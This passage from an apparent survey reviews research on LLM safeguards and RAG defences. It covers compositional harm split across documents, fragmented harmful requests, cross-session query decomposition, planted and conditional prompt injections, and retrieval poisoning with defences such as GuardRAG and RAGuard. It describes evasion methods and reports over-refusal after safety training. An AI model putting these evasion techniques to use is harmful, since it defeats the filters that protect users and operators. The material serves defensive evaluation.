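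AprielGuard caught 77% of the unsafe records and wrongly flagged 2% of the safe ones. Llama Guard 3 caught 23%, although it had caught 68% on a set of mostly short standard tests. Training on long texts may have helped AprielGuard, but these figures don't isolate that effect. AprielGuard had also trained on agent records, a format that may have been unfamiliar to Llama Guard 3. ServiceNow, which developed AprielGuard, also built the test.

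The same comparison includes Llama Prompt Guard 2, a version of Meta's small attack classifier. To fit its 512-token limit, the developers cut long inputs into overlapping chunks and used the highest chunk score. Its false-alarm rate for attacks was 17% on the standard attack tests and 71% on the agent records. Chunking may partly explain the higher rate. But two of IBM's Granite Guardian models also had false-alarm rates above 60% on the agent records without chunking, so the records' unusual format probably contributed too.

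### Using the relations between segments

Taking the highest score discards information about how one segment relates to the next, for example when one quotes a statement and the next condemns it. In *RST-Guarder*, Zhang and Wan (2026) try to keep this information by using Rhetorical Structure Theory, a linguistic theory of the role each part of a text plays in relation to the others, such as giving evidence for a claim or contrasting with it.

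A parser first divides a long response into segments and identifies the relations between them. An existing safeguard scores the segments, and the method combines the scores step by step along the structure the parser found. The method needs no new training data. Zhang and Wan report that it improved detection for a range of safeguards on several test sets and considerably reduced false alarms. Splitting a text into chunks and taking the highest score can't do both, because an extra chunk can never lower that score.

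Their method targets long responses, which usually have one author and a connected argument. A RAG system's combined input contains documents by different people, who may never have read each other's work. A parser might link a quotation to its condemnation within one article, but a geography book and a political speech may have no rhetorical relation for it to find.

### Chunks and compositional harm

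Chunking works on hidden passages because a passage makes up more of a chunk than of the full input, so the safeguard can judge it almost as if it stood alone. This benefit doesn't extend to compositional harm. When the two Varn statements fall into different chunks, the four-document proof applies, and each chunk lacks the context the safeguard needs.

An operator who chooses 64-word segments to find a single hateful sentence makes it less likely that any segment contains both halves of a compositional message. Segments of 512 words can keep more nearby statements together, but they also surround each harmful sentence with more harmless text, which brings back some of the dilution that chunking was meant to remove.

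Chen and colleagues check the whole input before the chunks, so their method could still connect distant statements. But dilution weakens the whole-input check even when the harmful text is complete and explicit. A compositional message gives the check less evidence, since neither half stands out from the surrounding text.

Sharpening the attention heads also keeps the whole input together, so the proof doesn't rule out this method. But the researchers chose heads that respond to complete unsafe texts. A sentence about where an ethnic group lives looks much like the Wikipedia text around it, and there is no obvious reason those heads would give it more weight. SafetyNIAH can't show whether they would, because every unsafe input in it contains a text that is labeled unsafe on its own.

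## Tests in which no single part is harmful

No published study appears to have tested hate-speech classifiers or LLM safeguards on hateful meaning that arises only when several retrieved documents are read together. Two existing tests come close. U-PLEAD combines targets and hostile expressions in new ways, but only within a single post. Indira Saravanan and Fraser controlled which documents a model received, but in their most harmful condition one document contained the whole answer. They also tested only the safety built into the answering models. They suggest using their benchmark to compare filters at different points in a RAG system, which would be a step towards a direct test.

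*Joint Detection of Constructive Speech, Hate Speech and Agreement in Online Conversations* (2026) reports that most systems still classify comments without the parent comment or the thread, which makes the gap less surprising. The closest earlier work it names, a 2022 study by Albanyan and Blanco, sorts replies to hateful tweets by whether they agree with the tweet. A classifier has to read both messages to do this, but the first is already hateful on its own.

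The closest evidence comes from tests using instructions to software agents, requests split into fragments, and sets of images. Little of it concerns hate speech. Its value also depends on whether anyone checked that each part was harmless alone, because a safeguard can catch one harmful part without combining anything. The tests also need harmless combinations, because without them a safeguard that flags every long input could appear to detect harm that arises only when the parts are combined.

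### Detection as more steps are added

*AgentHazard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) is a set of 2,653 tasks for agents, which are language models that run commands and edit files on a computer. Each task divides a harmful aim, such as stealing data or sabotaging software, into steps meant to look like ordinary technical work. The researchers gave four safeguards the first step, then the first two steps joined into one text, and so on. These inputs contained only the written steps, not what an agent did with them. The table shows the percentage of inputs that each safeguard labelled unsafe.

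| Safeguard | First step | First two | First three | First four (1,296 tasks only) | All steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 4.1 | 11.6 | 22.0 | 35.0 | 27.0 |
| Qwen3Guard (0.6B) | 2.3 | 5.3 | 11.5 | 22.9 | 16.6 |
| Qwen3Guard (4B) | 1.4 | 3.6 | 9.5 | 21.4 | 15.3 |
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 0.9 | 3.5 | 10.3 | 22.2 | 16.2 |

The four-step column covers only the 1,296 tasks with at least four steps, while the other columns cover all 2,653, so the four-step column can't be compared with the last one. The apparent drop in detection after the fourth step comes from this difference in tasks.

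The three-step column can be compared with the last column. The two contain the same text for any task with three steps or fewer, so any difference between them comes from the longer tasks. Llama Guard 3's detection rate rose by 5 points over all tasks when the steps after the third were included, which amounts to about 10 points among the longer tasks.

Even when given every step, Llama Guard 3 missed 73% of the tasks. The smallest Qwen3Guard did as well as one with 13 times as many parameters, and Feng and colleagues suggest that the safeguards' training data limits them more than their size does.

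Llama Guard 3's detection rate may rise from 4% to 27% simply because the longer inputs include later steps that are harmful by themselves, rather than because it can combine steps. The researchers infer from the low rates in the first column that individual steps look benign, but that column covers only the first step of each task. Some parts certainly aren't harmless, because in one of the set's ten attack strategies the attacker states the aim outright.

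Another of the paper's results casts doubt on whether the first steps were harmless as well. The researchers ran three agents built on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and had a judge model rate their behaviour after each step. After the first step, the judge found harmful behaviour in 23% to 34% of tasks, depending on the software that ran the agent. The judge was given the aim of each task, which may have made it more likely to rate behaviour as harmful. The paper also gives conflicting overall rates for two of the three agents, so the figures are approximate.

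Every task in the set is harmful, so the experiment can't measure false alarms. A safeguard that flagged 27% of all long technical instructions, harmful or not, would get the same final score as Llama Guard 3.

### Requests that a model has to infer

*Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir et al., 2026) compares how 15 language models respond to a harmful request when it is complete and when it is split into fragments. The models tested answer questions and are not classifiers, but the results are still relevant to LLM safeguards, which are also language models and have to make similar inferences.

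The researchers took 100 harmful requests from an existing test set, on subjects such as hacking, chemistry and deception, and made four versions of each. The first contains the full request. The second splits it into two fragments that complete each other. The third has three fragments, each needed to understand the next. The fourth has four fragments, and the model must work out an idea that connects them. After every version, the researchers used the same neutral question to ask the model to write up what the facts describe. They tested each version both alone and scattered through the text of a book, at total lengths of 16,000 and 64,000 tokens.

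A judge model scored each answer from 1 to 5 for how fully it met the harmful request. The safety ratio is the percentage of answers that scored below 5, so partly harmful answers count as safe, as do answers in which the model failed to put the fragments together. The table gives the average for all 15 models.

| Version of the request | No added text | 16,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
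| Complete | 100 | 96 | 95 |
| Two fragments | 60 | 46 | 45 |
| Three fragments in sequence | 54 | 43 | 41 |
| Four fragments with an unstated link | 52 | 40 | 40 |

Most of the drop in the safety ratio came from splitting the request. With no added text, the ratio fell from 100% to an average of 55% across the three split versions. Adding 64,000 tokens of text lowered that average only to 42%.

The effect varied widely between models. At 64,000 tokens, GPT-5.2 had safety ratios of 75% to 82% on the split versions, compared with 2% to 14% for Gemini 3 Flash. Splitting doesn't fully explain Gemini 3 Flash's low ratios, because it also gave a fully harmful answer to 45% of the complete requests at that length. Longer inputs didn't always reduce safety, and Qwen3-Next's safety ratio on the four-fragment version rose from 29% with no added text to 64% at the greatest length.

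Length had little effect on complete requests, which seems to contradict SafetyNIAH, where most safeguards missed a complete harmful text among a few thousand harmless words. The difference is probably due to the final question, which directs the model to the inserted facts, whereas a safeguard has to identify the relevant sentences without that guidance. Fu and colleagues also found little evidence that the position of the fragments mattered, although safeguards in SafetyNIAH did worst when the harmful text was in the middle.

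It is unclear how harmless the fragments were. Fu and colleagues required that no fragment state the complete request and that the fragments together imply it. A second model confirmed both conditions for nearly all the requests. But they acknowledge that some fragments contain signs of harmful intent, so a per-document filter might catch some of these inputs without combining the fragments.

### Combining the parts and recognising the harm

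A model can give a fully harmful answer only if it has combined the fragments, so poor comprehension can't explain those failures. A safe answer is harder to interpret, because the model may have refused or may have missed the connection. Fu and colleagues therefore split harmless requests in the same way. GPT-oss-20B reconstructed 95% to 100% of them at every length, which suggests that its safe answers to harmful fragments were mostly refusals and that it seldom refused harmless combinations. However, the accuracies are all multiples of 5%, so each may rest on as few as 20 examples.

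The researchers then examined the reasoning that GPT-oss-20B wrote before answering 16,000-token inputs. At low reasoning effort, the model combined the fragments without identifying the result as harmful in 72.7% of cases, noted a danger but answered anyway in 20.3%, and answered safely in 7%. At high effort, it failed to identify the harm in 13% of cases and answered safely in 76%.

The larger GPT-oss-120B improved in the same way. At 64,000 tokens, its average safety ratio on split requests rose from 12% with low effort to 40% with medium and 63% with high. Without the added text, it rose from 72% with low effort to 91% with medium, but only to 92% with high. An operator who uses such a model as a safeguard might therefore save computation by reserving high effort for long inputs. However, the safety ratio measures refusals, so the operator would first have to confirm that the model's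 verdicts improve too.

Su and colleagues had concluded from soft hate speech that models recognise stated hostility but have trouble reconstructing an unstated argument. In Fu and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the models reconstructed the aim but often did not object to it.

The difference in tasks may explain why the results disagree. Asking a model to write up the facts forces it to put them together, while a model asked for a verdict can answer without doing so. In both experiments, models did much better when the input stated the harm explicitly. A two-stage check therefore looks promising, with one model writing out what the documents jointly imply and a safeguard judging that text. Neither experiment tests such a check on documents, and the first model could invent a connection between them.

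*Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm* (2026) introduces MuPHI, a benchmark of images and captions that are harmless separately but harmful together. It also includes altered versions of these pairs that are harmless. Vision-language models, which process images and text, reliably recognised what the image and caption each contained but failed to work out how the two produced harm together. Their verdicts also changed little between the harmful pairs and the harmless versions.

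MuPHI's counterparts are the closest match to the four documents about the Varn, where replacing one document turns a harmful pair into a harmless one. A model that classifies both pairs the same way hasn't used the connection between the parts, even if it classifies one pair correctly. Training detectors on labelled pairs improved their results on similar pairs but helped little with other kinds of harm.

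### Finding the related parts

In a RAG system, the retriever delivers the parts together, but when a user spreads questions over separate chats, the safeguard has a harder task because it must first find the earlier questions that belong with the current one. In *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a defence for this case and measured how much of its error came from poor retrieval and how much from poor judgement.

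One system stores past queries. When a new query arrives, an embedding model finds the most similar past ones, and a general-purpose language model judges whether the whole group serves a harmful aim. The test data include harmful and harmless aims, each split into several queries, and the labels apply to the aims rather than to individual queries.

Ordinary embedding models are poorly suited to finding queries that share an aim because they match queries by meaning. Queries about ticket printing and online marketplaces differ in meaning, but both could serve a plan to sell fake concert tickets. Liao and colleagues trained a 22-million-parameter model to place queries with the same aim close together. On reworded queries, its top five results contained 50.2% of the related queries. The best of the other models, which has 600 million parameters, retrieved 43.8%.

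The researchers also ran the test with perfect retrieval to isolate errors of judgement. They gave the safeguard model five queries chosen at random from those known to share the aim. The next table compares this with the trained retriever. The false-alarm columns, calculated from the paper's precision and recall, show how many harmless queries were flagged for every 100 harmful queries in the test.

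| Model used as safeguard | Harmful queries missed, trained retriever | Harmful queries missed, perfect retrieval | False alarms, trained retriever | False alarms, perfect retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 28.0% | 26.6% | 11.8 | 8.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 25.9% | 23.2% | 7.1 | 4.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 41.5% | 37.7% | 2.9 | 0.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.5% | 22.5% | 7.4 | 4.2 |

Perfect retrieval reduced misses by less than 4 percentage points for every model. Even when given five queries that belonged together, the safeguard model still missed at least 22% of harmful queries. Some of these misses may be unavoidable, since even a person can't always infer an aim from five random pieces. Retrieval errors had a larger relative effect on false alarms, presumably because the model sometimes mistook unrelated queries for parts of a plan.

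Liao and colleagues nevertheless call retrieval the dominant lever, because detection improved greatly with the number of past queries supplied. With the trained retriever, Llama-3.1-8B caught 49.5% of harmful queries when given one past query and 76.5% when given five. But once the safeguard model has five past queries, better retrieval can remove few of the remaining misses. A larger safeguard model did not solve the problem either, as Qwen3-14B raised the fewest false alarms but missed the most harmful queries.

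Oddly, with a single past query, detection was better when the trained retriever chose the query than when perfect retrieval supplied one known to share the new query's aim. For Qwen3-4B, the detection rates were 53.8% and 41.8%, respectively. The researchers suggest that their retriever picks the most revealing query, while perfect retrieval picks one at random from those that share the aim. The retriever might also return a query from a different harmful plan, which would make the new query look suspicious and lead the model to flag it correctly, but because of a plan it isn't part of.

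Retrieval is harder in a larger collection. The researchers placed the test queries among 50,000 real ones from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with chatbots. The trained retriever's top result shared the test query's aim 95.7% of the time, which fell to 77.2% when they added queries that were similar in meaning but had a different aim. With more competing aims in the collection, the rates across all the retrievers ranged from 51% to 62% for harmful queries and from 88% to 96% for harmless ones. This test measured only retrieval, but its results mean the previous table probably understates how much poor retrieval would matter to a large service.

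Another experiment in the paper gives some indication of whether the separate queries were harmless. Eight models received similar queries derived from 600 harmful aims. They refused 3.2% outright and 7.2% in part, so about nine in ten seemed acceptable enough to answer in full. GPT-5.2 partly refused 19.2%, which suggests that a minority contained some sign of the harmful aim.

The defence requires the operator to store and search private conversations, and a user can avoid it by switching accounts. A RAG operator has neither problem, because the documents are already in the collection. But the method is hard to apply to documents because it relies on identifying the task that the queries serve, and the geography book and the rant about the lower town serve no common task. A safeguard would have to identify what they imply together instead.

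### Images that are harmless one by one

Lv, Cui and colleagues (2026) checked the parts more carefully in *Safe Alone, Unsafe Together*. They collected 1,434 sets of images that are harmful only in combination, 270 of them about hate and extremism, and the same number of harmless sets. In one example, images of scattered pills, an empty medicine bottle and a man lying down suggest an overdose when seen together. Two annotators examined every image separately before judging the set, and the team revised or removed sets that remained ambiguous after discussion.

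The table shows results on 574 test sets, half of them harmful. An asterisk marks systems that received the images pasted into a single picture.

| System | Harmful sets caught | Harmless sets passed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 5.6% | 99.3% |
| OpenAI moderation* | 16.4% | 96.5% |
| Baidu image moderation* | 22.0% | 96.5% |
| Tencent image moderation* | 30.0% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 45.0% | 96.2% |
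| GPT-5.4* | 58.5% | 89.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.6% | 93.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.1% | 81.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.1% | 67.3% |
| MiShield-8B | 92.0% | 90.2% |

Llama Guard 4, the only trained safeguard in the comparison apart from the researchers' own, classified nearly every set as safe. General-purpose models did much better, as they had on soft hate speech. The commercial moderation services are designed for single images, so the researchers pasted each set into one image for them. That format probably explains part of the services' low scores, since it lowered GPT-5.4's score by 17 points. The scores of GPT-5.4, Gemini and Claude may be too high, because the researchers used these three models to help label the sets.

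Lv and colleagues trained a safeguard called MiShield, starting from Qwen3-VL-8B. Before giving a verdict, it writes three sentences about the important objects in the images, how they relate, and what they imply together. Training raised the share of harmful sets it caught from 45% to 92%, but also its false-alarm rate from 3.8% to 9.8%. Overall accuracy rose from 70.6% to 91.1%. Annotators who reviewed 200 of its verdicts agreed with 88% of them.

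This is a large gain, but the training and test data come from the same collection. Image generators produced most of the harmful image sets, while the researchers say they collected the harmless ones. If the two groups differ in style, MiShield may have learned to recognise the style as well as the harm.

The harmless sets also do not recombine images from the harmful sets. The four-document proof depends on the same parts appearing in both harmful and harmless combinations. Without that control, a system could do fairly well by adding up weak signs of harm in individual images, such as pills or empty bottles, while ignoring how the images relate.

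The paper's test of which of the three sentences matters is hard to interpret. Leaving out the sentence on how objects relate lowered accuracy by only one point, to 90.1%, which is surprising for a task that is supposed to depend on relations. But according to the text, this comparison used a smaller, 4-billion-parameter model, and elsewhere the paper reports an accuracy of only 87.6% for that model with all three sentences.

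Results were worse for real videos than for Lv and colleagues' image sets. Wang and colleagues first tested artificial videos whose separate components their annotators almost always found harmless, then repeated the test on videos from social media. In one group, GPT-5.4 caught 12.5% of the harmful videos and Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 32.8%. In a second group, Gemini caught 18%, or 36% when given instructions based on a taxonomy of this kind of harm, the highest rate in the test. The percentages are consistent with groups of 128 and 50 harmful videos, so the estimates are rough, but the failure clearly isn't limited to artificial examples.

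The models let through 96% to 100% of the harmless videos, so nearly all their errors were missed harmful videos. On the image sets, by contrast, most of Claude Opus 4.6's errors were false alarms.

### False alarms on harmless combinations

A false-alarm rate of 10% would be a bigger problem in ordinary traffic than in the test, where half the sets are harmful, because harmful combinations should be far rarer. Suppose that one set in 1,000 is harmful and MiShield performs as it did in the test. Among 100,000 sets, it would catch 92 of the 100 harmful ones and wrongly flag about 9,750 others, so fewer than one alarm in 100 would be correct. GPT-5.4 would do only slightly better. Ordinary photographs might cause fewer false alarms than the test sets, but the rate would have to be much lower before an operator could block every flagged set automatically.

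In many of these errors, the model infers a connection that isn't there. In one case, GPT-5.4 mistook pictures of collectibles, cash and handwritten records for evidence of an illegal deal, although they fit an ordinary exchange between hobbyists. MiShield judged that set harmless but made similar mistakes on others. It also missed harmful sets, for example by mistaking pills and a digital scale for sweets and their packaging. Making a safeguard more likely to infer connections may correct the second kind of error but make the first more common.

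A safeguard could often infer false connections between retrieved documents, because the retriever selects them for being on the same subject. For example, a page about where an ethnic group lives and an angry page about crime in the same town often reach the model together, but most such pairs don't amount to an attack on the group.

False alarms are even more frequent when one part looks harmful but the rest makes it acceptable. *Multi2AV-Safety* (2026) tests six models on 428 image-text pairs from an earlier collection. The image or the text may look unsafe alone, but the combination is harmless, for instance because it refers to a work of fiction. PerceptGuard, the best of the six models, wrongly flagged 42.5% of the pairs. The pairs were chosen to be difficult, so the rate on everyday material should be lower.

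Training a model to refuse harmful requests more often can also make it refuse more harmless ones. Fu and colleagues compared a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model with two versions of it that other researchers had trained for safety. On split requests, the average safety ratio rose from 34% for the original to 82% for one version and 55% for the other. But the share of harmless single prompts refused also rose, from 1.6% to 41.2% and 36.4%, respectively. Fu and colleagues measured these refusals on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts worded to resemble unsafe ones, rather than on harmless fragments, so the rate for harmless combinations could be higher or lower.

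## Tests of detectors for instructions and false claims planted in documents

A safeguard can miss a planted instruction even when the whole instruction is in one document. An instruction to answer only in emoji, or to send a file to a certain address, may not match anything on the safeguard's list of harms. The safeguard can also miss a false claim, since an invented date looks just like a real one.

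In *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines*, Rai (2026) ran the smallest version of Llama Guard 3 on retrieved text with and without planted instructions. The model flagged 43.7% of the texts with an instruction and 45.9% of the harmless ones, so its flags were practically useless for detecting planted instructions.

### What injection detectors respond to

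Developers train separate detectors on examples of text written to redirect a model. Typical examples include commands to ignore earlier instructions or take on a new role, and requests for private data.

*Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) tested three released detectors: ProtectAI-v2, from the security company Protect AI, and two sizes of Meta's Prompt Guard 2. They missed only 1% to 14% of jailbreaks that users type directly. To test indirect attacks, Biswas added one instruction to the end of each email or table. Sixty of the instructions inserted harmful content, such as a scam. Another 150 changed the form of the answer, for example by demanding emoji or a cipher. Biswas set each detector's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary prompts, then used the same threshold on the documents. For the last row of the table, Biswas asked a general-purpose model whether the text contained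 an injection.

| Detector | Missed, harmful content | Missed, changed form | Harmless documents flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI-v2 | 65.0% | 69.3% | 39.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 21.7% | 69.3% | 14.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (22M) | 90.0% | 96.7% | 2.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 46.7% | 80.5% | 0.1% |

ProtectAI-v2 flagged harmless documents more often than documents with an instruction to change the answer's form. A better threshold wouldn't fix the three trained detectors. When Biswas reset their thresholds to allow 1% false alarms on these documents, all three missed at least 96% of the instructions to change the answer's form. Qwen is more promising because its scores usually ranked documents with an instruction above harmless ones, but its threshold was too high for documents.

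About two in five of the missed instructions worked on a small Qwen model with no other defence, roughly the same share as in the whole set.

To find out why the detectors missed harmless-sounding instructions, Biswas tested the instructions alone and inside a document. ProtectAI-v2 gave them an average score of 0.523 alone but 0.070 inside a document. The added length did not cause the drop, since the average was 0.600 with 600 characters of meaningless padding but 0.007 with 600 characters of coherent text. Ordinary dilution should have lowered the score with either kind of filler. Prompt Guard 2 scored the instructions close to zero with or without a document, which suggests that it responds to harmful wording and does little to distinguish instructions from other sentences. Such a detector has the same weakness as the safeguards it is meant to supplement.

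### Detectors built for retrieved text

Rai's own detector, nokast-secureRAG, reads the user's question together with the retrieved text and labels the pair "safe", "suspicious" or "malicious-instruction". It has about 0.5 billion parameters. A larger model wrote 5,233 examples, an even larger one relabelled them without seeing the original labels, and Rai trained the detector on examples where both labels matched.

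The next table gives results on 659 test examples. The last column comes from 120 pairs of texts that share a sentence, such as a command to delete earlier output. The sentence is legitimate in one text, such as a software manual, and an attack in the other. A detector gets credit for a pair only if it labels both texts correctly.

| Detector | Planted instructions caught | Harmless texts flagged | Both texts in a pair correct |
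|---|---|---|---|
| nokast-secureRAG | 99.4% | 2.6% | 75.0% |
| ProtectAI-v2 | 88.8% | 7.0% | 54.2% |
| Prompt Guard, first version | 90.0% | 69.0% | 9.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 (1B) | 43.7% | 45.9% | 26.7% |
| Keyword filter | 68.8% | 12.9% | 17.5% |

Prompt Guard caught most attacks but also flagged most harmless texts, because manuals and how-to pages contain many commands. Its score on the pairs was the lowest in the table because it rarely let the legitimate text in each pair through.

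The question contributed less to nokast-secureRAG's results than its design suggests. When Rai left the question blank, the detector still caught 98.7% of the attacks, and its false alarms rose only from about 9 to 13 among 342 harmless texts. Rai concludes that the question helps mainly in ambiguous cases, citing the pairs as evidence. But the surrounding text also differs between the two halves of a pair, so a detector can distinguish them without the question, as ProtectAI-v2 did in more than half the cases. A stricter test would keep the document the same and change only the user's request, as in Chang and colleagues' example of the line about sending a report.

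The attacks in this test also seem easy to recognise. A keyword filter caught more than two thirds of them, and the same phrases recur in the training and test data. This may explain why ProtectAI-v2 caught 89% of attacks here but only about a third in Biswas's test, with a very lenient threshold of 0.028.

In *MIPIAD*, Muhtadi and Tazwar (2026) built a detector for English and Bangla. They started from BIPIA, the same collection of planted instructions that Biswas used, and machine-translated the instructions and host documents into Bangla. They placed instructions at the start, middle or end of emails, tables, question-answering passages, abstracts and code. The training and test sets used different categories of instruction.

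Their best detector takes a weighted average of two scores, one from a 1.5-billion-parameter language model trained for the task and the other from a simple classifier that counts short character sequences. They chose the weights on separate examples.

Combining the trained language model with character counts gave an F1 score of 0.92, compared with 0.89 for the language model alone. These scores are less impressive given that another model in the comparison flagged every text and still scored 0.83. It scored that high because about 71% of the test texts contained an attack, although the paper gives a ratio of ten attacks to one harmless text. The reported precision and recall imply that the language model alone flagged about 53% of harmless texts, while the combination flagged about 11% of them and missed about 11% of the attacks. Adding the character counts therefore helped far more than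 the 0.03 gain in F1 suggests.

Detecting a planted instruction also doesn't stop it unless the system responds effectively. In a test with seven chatbots, Muhtadi and Tazwar added a warning to the chatbot's instructions when a document was flagged, instead of blocking the document. The success rate of planted instructions fell from 31.1% to 21.2% in English and from 26.0% to 20.2% in Bangla.

### Instructions that wait for a later message

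Szczepaniak, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *Defusing Explosive Prompts*, studied planted instructions that take effect only under a condition, such as the user saying "thanks". They tested three released detectors (Prompt Guard 2, PIGuard and PIShield), then retrained all three on conditional instructions and added their own detector, DeFuse. Prompt Guard 2 and PIGuard classify the text directly, PIShield passes it through a language model and classifies the model's internal state, and DeFuse scores overlapping windows of 15 words and takes the highest score.

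The middle columns of the table show how many conditional instructions each detector caught at a false-alarm rate of 1% on a fixed set of documents. The last two columns show how often the attacks on an AI agent would still have succeeded if the detector had screened everything the agent's tools returned. Without a detector, the attacks succeeded 34.3% of the time.

| Detector | Caught, as released | Caught, retrained | Attacks succeeding, as released | Attacks succeeding, retrained |
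|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 | 52.7% | 87.8% | 22.7% | 7.5% |
| PIGuard | 40.5% | 89.5% | 31.7% | 8.1% |
| PIShield | 13.4% | 99.2% | 9.7% | 29.2% |
| DeFuse | – | 99.6% | – | 25.8% |

Retraining raised detection on the fixed documents for every detector, which supports the researchers' view that unfamiliar training data was the main problem. But performance on the documents poorly predicted how well a detector protected the agent. The released version of PIShield caught the fewest instructions in documents but protected the agent best. After retraining, PIShield and DeFuse performed best on the documents but gave the agent the least protection.

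The researchers attribute the poor results of those two retrained detectors to technical settings. They had trained PIShield on shorter inputs than it received from the agent. DeFuse gave so many harmless texts nearly the maximum score that the threshold had to be extremely strict. When they allowed false alarms on 5% of the tools' outputs, attack success with DeFuse fell to 3.0%. However, an agent may read many such outputs in one task, and any of them could trigger a false alarm.

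### Ways to mismeasure a detector

Biswas reports having to discard several early measurements, including one in which the detectors scored instructions without a host document. This kind of test would overstate detection by ProtectAI-v2, whose scores for harmless-sounding instructions fell to about a seventh once they were placed in a document. It also tests the wrong thing, because an instruction on its own looks like an ordinary user request.

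The corrected test may not have fixed this completely. Its median input had only 19 tokens, one more than the median for the standalone prompts, so many of the host documents must have been a line or two long, much shorter than retrieved chunks usually are.

Another early measurement counted harmless instructions as attacks. BIPIA includes requests to recommend a book, for example, and a detector that gives such a request a low score is arguably right. Suppose a test has 60 real attacks and 40 harmless requests, all labelled as attacks. A detector that flags 50 of the real attacks and nothing else catches 83% of them, but its measured detection rate is 50%.

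Harmless instructions are hard to separate from attacks. Biswas's paper gives translating a response as an example of a harmless instruction, but its final test includes translation among the attacks. Muhtadi and Tazwar label a text by whether it contains any inserted instruction, so their detector may learn to find inserted text, whatever its content. An operator who wants to block only dangerous instructions would need different labels.

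A detector can also succeed on a test by picking up an irrelevant difference between the attacks and the harmless texts. Biswas trained a detector on standalone prompts and found that it flagged almost every document, with or without an instruction, because it had learned to recognise unfamiliar kinds of text.

Document length can reveal the label in a similar way, because adding an instruction makes a document longer. In Szczepaniak and colleagues' test of different lengths, a 20-word email gives DeFuse two windows to score, and adding an instruction raises that to six. If every window received an independent random score, the highest of six would beat the highest of two 75% of the time, so a useless detector would have a ranking score of 0.75, where 0.5 is chance. At 2,000 words, the counts are 398 and 402, and the advantage disappears. DeFuse's ranking score was 1.000 at 20 words and 0.998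 at 2,000, so it doesn't depend on the difference in length. A test that compares short harmless messages with long attacked documents could be much more misleading.

Longer emails caused a different problem for DeFuse in the same test, because each extra window added another chance of a false alarm. With a fixed threshold of 0.5, it wrongly flagged 6.4% of 20-word emails, 30.6% of 100-word emails and every 2,000-word email. The 100-word figure would be about 45% if errors in different windows were independent, so overlap between windows seems to reduce the effect.

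Szczepaniak and colleagues also found that every ordinary planted instruction in their test set appeared in the training data, often word for word. They therefore don't report the retrained detectors' detection rates on those instructions, since a high rate could come from memorization alone. For conditional instructions, they removed the 6.6% of test examples that overlapped. They still describe the gains from retraining as limited to attacks like those in the training data.

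### Comparing documents to find false claims

Detectors trained on instructions offer little protection against documents that simply state something false. When Rai tested nokast-secureRAG on 300 passages written to make a RAG system give a wrong answer, it flagged two (0.7%). The same model had flagged 14.3% before training, so training it to recognise instructions seems to have made it less likely to flag text without them.

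One way to find false claims is to look for patterns across the retrieved documents. In *GuardRAG* (2026), Jiao, Wei and colleagues start from the observation that passages planted to support one false answer tend to resemble each other more than honest passages do. Their system works in these steps:

1. It retrieves ten passages instead of five and removes near-copies.
2. It turns the rest into vectors and groups those that lie close together, with a distance limit that depends on the query.
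3. It gives each group of three or more passages a suspicion score, which rises with the group's relevance to the query, its size and its compactness.
4. It removes the group with the highest score and passes the remaining passages to the language model.

If two groups are equally relevant, a group of five passages at an average distance of 0.3 from its centre scores about twice as high as a group of three at 0.5. The system has no minimum score for removal, so it always deletes a group if any group has three members.

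Jiao and colleagues tested the defence on three collections of factual questions, with six language models and five planted passages per question. In the main attack, the models gave the planted answer 4.0%, 0.8% and 8.0% of the time on the three collections. An attacker who knew the method and spread the passages out succeeded 23% of the time, compared with 77% without a defence.

GuardRAG can also remove genuine documents because they agree with each other. When the researchers added paraphrases of correct passages and planted nothing, it removed more than a third of the genuine passages, and accuracy fell from 90% to 72%. If five newspapers report the same attack on the Varn, the system might delete all five reports. It would keep the geography book and the rant about the lower town, because two documents are too few to count as a group.

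Two unrelated systems are called RAGuard. Kumar, Nielson and colleagues (2026), in *RAGuard*, remove one document at a time and watch how the answer changes. Their system retrieves five passages, generates an answer from all of them, and then generates five more answers, each with a different passage left out. Every passage receives the score

*A*ᵢ = (1 − *s*ᵢ) + 0.5 × max(0, Δ*H*ᵢ),

where *s*ᵢ is the similarity between the full answer and the answer without passage *i*, and Δ*H*ᵢ is how much the model's uncertainty falls when the passage is removed. The system discards the passage with the highest score and generates the final answer, having already run the model six times.

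On one collection of factual questions, with false passages substituted for 10% of the examples, attacks succeeded 10.1% of the time without this filter and never with it. However, each condition included only 33 to 190 queries that an attack could have affected, and zero successes in 33 tries is compatible with a true rate as high as 9%.

These tests contained at most one false passage per query. If two passages make the same false claim, removing either one leaves the other in place, so the answer barely changes and both receive low scores. Kumar and colleagues call this the central known weakness of their method. They have written a version that removes several passages in turn but haven't yet measured how well it works. GuardRAG has the opposite weakness, because it needs at least three similar passages before it can act.

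Compositional harm might be easier for this RAGuard to detect than a repeated false claim. If a model combines the two Varn documents into a call for expulsion, removing either document should change the answer considerably. But the same is true of the two chunks about a company's revenue. The score measures how much an answer depends on a passage, so a legitimate passage also scores high if no other passage can replace it. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that their filter can therefore remove the most informative passage.

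*Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes the other RAGuard, which also retrieves extra passages but judges each one separately. It splits a passage in half and measures how unpredictable each half is to a language model. A large difference between the halves, or one very unpredictable half, suggests that someone has tampered with the passage. The system also removes passages that are unusually similar to the query, because attackers often copy the query's wording to get their text retrieved.

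The similarity rule is puzzling as the paper states it, because nearly every honest passage the retriever returns should exceed the cut-off. The cut-off is set from a random sample of the database so that only the most similar 2.5% of texts exceed it, and a retriever picks the few most similar texts out of millions. The software may calculate the cut-off differently. Either way, each passage gets a fixed verdict for a given query, so this RAGuard is a per-document filter, and the proof about the four Varn documents applies to it.

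### Answering from each passage separately

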